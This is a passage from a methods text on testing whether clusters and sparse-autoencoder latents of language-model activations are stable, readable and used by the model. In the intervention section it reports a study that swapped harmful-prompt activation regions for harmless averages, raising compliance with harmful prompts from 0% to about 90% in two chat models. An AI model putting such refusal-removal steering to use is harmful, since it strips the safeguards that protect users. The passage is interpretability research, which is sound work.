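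As the number of clusters *K* grows, new clusters eventually only repeat existing ones. One way to find that point is to take each new cluster and its nearest neighbour, show a judge unlabelled examples from both, and ask which examples belong together. If the judge does no better than guessing for most pairs, the previous *K* was large enough. The independence score in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* serves a similar purpose, because it falls when categories overlap in meaning.

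New clusters can also be distinguishable but all repeat the same distinction, as when every colour cluster splits into an English one and a French one. In that case, a code with several active latents is a better choice than a larger *K*.

### Stability and the adjusted Rand index

A stability test runs the method on two separate samples with different random seeds, then uses both results to assign the same held-out activations to clusters. The cluster numbers won't match between runs, so the comparison has to use pairs of activations. Two runs agree on a pair if both put its members in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters.

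The raw share of agreeing pairs is misleading with many clusters, because most pairs are apart in any partition. Two unrelated partitions into 1,000 equal clusters agree on about 99.8% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let *S* be the number of pairs that are together in both partitions, *A* and *B* the numbers together in the first and in the second, and *T* the number of all pairs. Then

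$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T}.$$

The term *AB*/*T* is the value of *S* expected by chance. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Take the partitions {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and {1,2},{3,4,5,6}. The first puts 3 + 3 = 6 pairs together and the second 1 + 6 = 7. Four pairs are together in both: 1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6. There are 15 pairs in all, so chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and

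$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{4-2.8}{6.5-2.8} \approx 0.32.$$

The partitions differ only in where they put item 3, but that is one item out of six.

ARI can also compare clusters with existing labels, in which case a low value means that the clusters don't match the labels. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) clustered mathematics problems by their SAE latents and got an ARI of 0.039 against the data set's topic labels. The paper attributes this low score to the clusters reflecting other properties, such as solution length and difficulty. That may be right, but random clusters would also score near zero, so the explanation needs support from a high ARI between runs.

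An overall score can hide a mixture of good and bad clusters. To examine them one by one, one can pair the centroids of two runs to maximize total cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this to SAEs. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

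A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Overlap fell as the total number of latents or the number active at once increased, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on activation strengths were more stable than TopK SAEs.

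Many latents without a partner in the other SAE were still easy to read, so a readable latent can be missing from the next run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what the unstable latents contribute. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This is higher than 42%, but the SAEs were half the size and the match used only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction, and removing stable latents did much more damage than removing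 four times as many unstable ones.

Together, the unstable latents spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. The SAEs represented this subspace with different axes, which resembles the arbitrary loadings of a factor analyzer. When single directions are unstable, the subspace they span may still be stable, so its stability is worth checking.

Clusters can also change between runs. Rumbelow changed the order of the data and found that a single run was enough to rank regions by stability, using the number of members and how closely they agree in direction. The top fifth had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their matches in other runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. The starting point can affect the result as well as the seed, as it did for the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained.

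When ARI is low, using fewer clusters or more data may help. When only some clusters fail to recur, researchers can keep the others and report how many they dropped. For SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Random data

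High stability doesn't prove that clusters exist. K-means with two clusters will split a long, smooth cloud of points across the middle every time, so the ARI between runs will be close to 1. The control is to repeat the whole procedure, including centring and scaling, on random vectors drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Such a baseline might be high, since Heimersheim's unchecked figure for explained variance on random data is 70% to 85%.

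If real activations and random data give about the same explained variance and ARI, the clusters reflect only the overall shape of the activation distribution. PCA would describe that shape with fewer numbers. Another layer might have clearer groups, but it should also be compared with random data.

Random vectors have no passages to read, but they can still provide a baseline for readability. A researcher can fit centroids to the random vectors, assign the real activations to those centroids, and have a judge read the resulting clusters. A simpler baseline uses randomly chosen activations as centroids and never updates them. This would be the clustering counterpart of the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested. In one version, they required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. That SAE lost only about 6% of the explained variance and matched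 the fully trained SAE on interpretability. Readable clusters are therefore weak evidence for the algorithm unless they are more readable than those from such a baseline.

### Random networks

A second control uses the same text with a different network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the original weight matrix. Another kept the trained token embeddings, and a third was the model as it was before training. A stricter control used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

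A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored higher. The control with random token vectors scored close to chance.

This doesn't mean that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised networks differed in the variety of tokens that activate a latent, measured by entropy. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, but in randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't rise. The randomised networks' latents were therefore readable mainly because each responded to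 one or a few tokens.

No one seems to have published the same test for clusters of language model activations. A random network would probably produce readable clusters here too, because its residual stream still carries each token's own vector, and k-means would group repeated tokens. The Qwen clusters for "org" and for full stops are groups of repeated tokens, so only the intervention indicates that the trained model responds to their centroids.

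If clusters from the random network are as interpretable as those from the trained network, any claim should be limited to clusters that the random network doesn't reproduce. Subtracting each token's average activation before clustering would also remove much of the information about the token's identity, so the clusters would depend more on context.

Clusters may also reflect only the words of the text. Rumbelow built regions from harmful and harmless prompts in chat models. At the best layers, 99% to 100% of harmful prompts fell in regions with no harmless ones. When k-means grouped the same prompts by word frequencies, with nearly the same number of clusters, the figure was 27%. Vocabulary therefore does not fully explain the separation, though the harmful and harmless prompts came from different data sets and may still differ in style.

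### Blind reading

A person or language model who knows where a set of examples came from can find a theme too easily. A blind test has four steps:

1. From each cluster or latent, draw the same number of held-out examples, either at random or from the same top percentage.
2. Show some of them to one judge, who writes a label.
3. Give the label to a second judge, together with a mix of new examples and decoys from elsewhere, and ask which ones fit.
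4. Hide from both judges which method produced the examples.

The first step avoids the unequal pools of the Qwen study. The decoys in the third step should contain the same highlighted token as the real examples, because otherwise the judge could succeed without looking at the context. For a cluster of "in" in medical contexts, the decoys would be "in" from recipes, contracts and sports reports.

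*The belief-action gap in language model agents* controlled for sentence position. It compared the cluster of each sentence in which the model committed to an action with the cluster of a position-matched sentence from the same decision. Without this control, a cluster that seemed to represent commitment might only mark how far the reasoning had progressed.

With 100 examples, half of them decoys, a judge who guesses will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 60 looks convincing if only one cluster is tested, but out of 1,000 meaningless clusters, about 28 would score at least 60 by luck. Retesting the clusters that pass on new examples will remove most of these false positives.

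The way a cluster fails suggests what to change. A score near 50% with same-token decoys means that the cluster represents only the token and should be labeled that way. If the examples nearest the centroid fit the label but randomly chosen members don't, the cluster is coherent only near its center, and a stricter distance threshold would help. If the cluster contains two separate themes, it should be split.

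### Testing the effect on the model

The usual test of whether a model uses a cluster is to change an activation and compare the output with the output after a random change. The random change must have the same length, since any large enough push will alter the text. If the cluster's change is *δ*, the control is

$$\delta' = \|\delta\|\,\frac{u}{\|u\|},$$

with *u* drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and the activations' covariance. Uniformly random directions make a weaker control, because many of them point where activations hardly vary.

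Removing directions needs the same care, because removing equal numbers of them doesn't guarantee changes of equal size. Thirty random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space contain, on average, only 1.3% of an activation's squared length, while thirty directions through cluster means may contain far more.

Rumbelow's intervention on refusal shows how much the choice of control matters. For 32 harmful prompts, it removed the part of the activation that lay along the harmful regions and replaced it with the average value for harmless regions. In layer 14, this raised compliance from 0% to 88% in Gemma-2-2B-it and to 91% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing the harmful part without replacing it gave 0% compliance in Gemma and 34% in Llama, and removing the same number of random directions gave 0% in both. The random control only removed directions, so it matches the removal-only test, where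 it shows no difference for Gemma. A control for the full swap would also have to add a replacement.

The swap worked at different layers from those that separated harmful from harmless prompts most cleanly. At the layers with the cleanest separation, compliance reached only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama, so finding clear clusters does not replace testing them with an intervention.

Replacing an activation with a centroid is a crude intervention because it erases everything else at that position. In the earlier example, a red French noun has activation $4c_{\text{red}} + 2l_{\text{French}} + g_{\text{noun}}$. With one cluster per colour, the centroid for blue is $4c_{\text{blue}} + l_1 + l_2$ plus a fifth of each role vector. Substituting this centroid changes the colour but also makes the language and the role ambiguous. The model can recover some of the lost information from earlier positions,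 which may hide the damage in a short test.

Adding the difference between two centroids is more precise. Here $m_{\text{blue}} - m_{\text{red}} = 4(c_{\text{blue}} - c_{\text{red}})$, so adding it gives a blue French noun. Real centroids will differ in other ways too, so the two clusters should match in everything except the concept.

If the random control has the same effect, or the model stops producing usable text, the first thing to try is a smaller change. The second problem occurred at Llama's final layer in the refusal test, where 30 of 32 outputs were empty. If a smaller change has no specific effect either, the group still describes the activations, but there is no evidence that the model uses it.

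### Comparing methods fairly

Claims that one method beats another often depend on differences in set-up. A fair comparison gives each method the same dictionary size, number of active latents and training data, and makes the same use of labels.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good model for the first two. It compared dictionaries with 4, 8 and 16 times as many vectors as dimensions, and with about 32, 64 and 128 active latents respectively. It averaged results over 113 classification tasks and reported the variation between seeds. K-means assigns each activation to one cluster, so its closest match is an SAE with one active latent and the same number of vectors. Results for SAEs with more active latents then show what the extra latents add.

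Comparisons between representations must also give the classifier the same number of latents from each. Using a single region of Rumbelow's 203-region code, a classifier reached 64.1% accuracy, against 65.2% using a single dimension of the raw activation. Using all the regions, it reached 78.6%, against 95.9% using all the dimensions. Reporting only the first comparison would make the code look almost lossless.

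Unequal training data can be hard to notice, because two methods can reconstruct activations about equally well without having had enough data to find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to that of the large run early on. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched those of the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

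When Ghosh and colleagues chose widely spaced activations instead of random ones, interpretability scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. Because data selection affects these results, a method that clusters a filtered sample should be compared with an SAE trained on the same sample.

Labels can make the largest difference to scores. In the AxBench detection test, SAE latents scored 0.755 with a latent already chosen for each concept, and 0.911 when labelled texts were used to pick the best latent. Rumbelow's regions were also chosen using labelled texts, so their score of 0.937 should be compared with 0.911. That comparison still slightly favours the regions, because 0.937 was the best test score among ten settings of the method. Choosing the setting on the training texts would remove this advantage.

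A comparison also needs a simple baseline without a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAEs did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve the results. If a plain classifier on raw activations does as well as the clusters, clustering is useful only for what the classifier can't do, such as revealing a category that nobody had thought to label.
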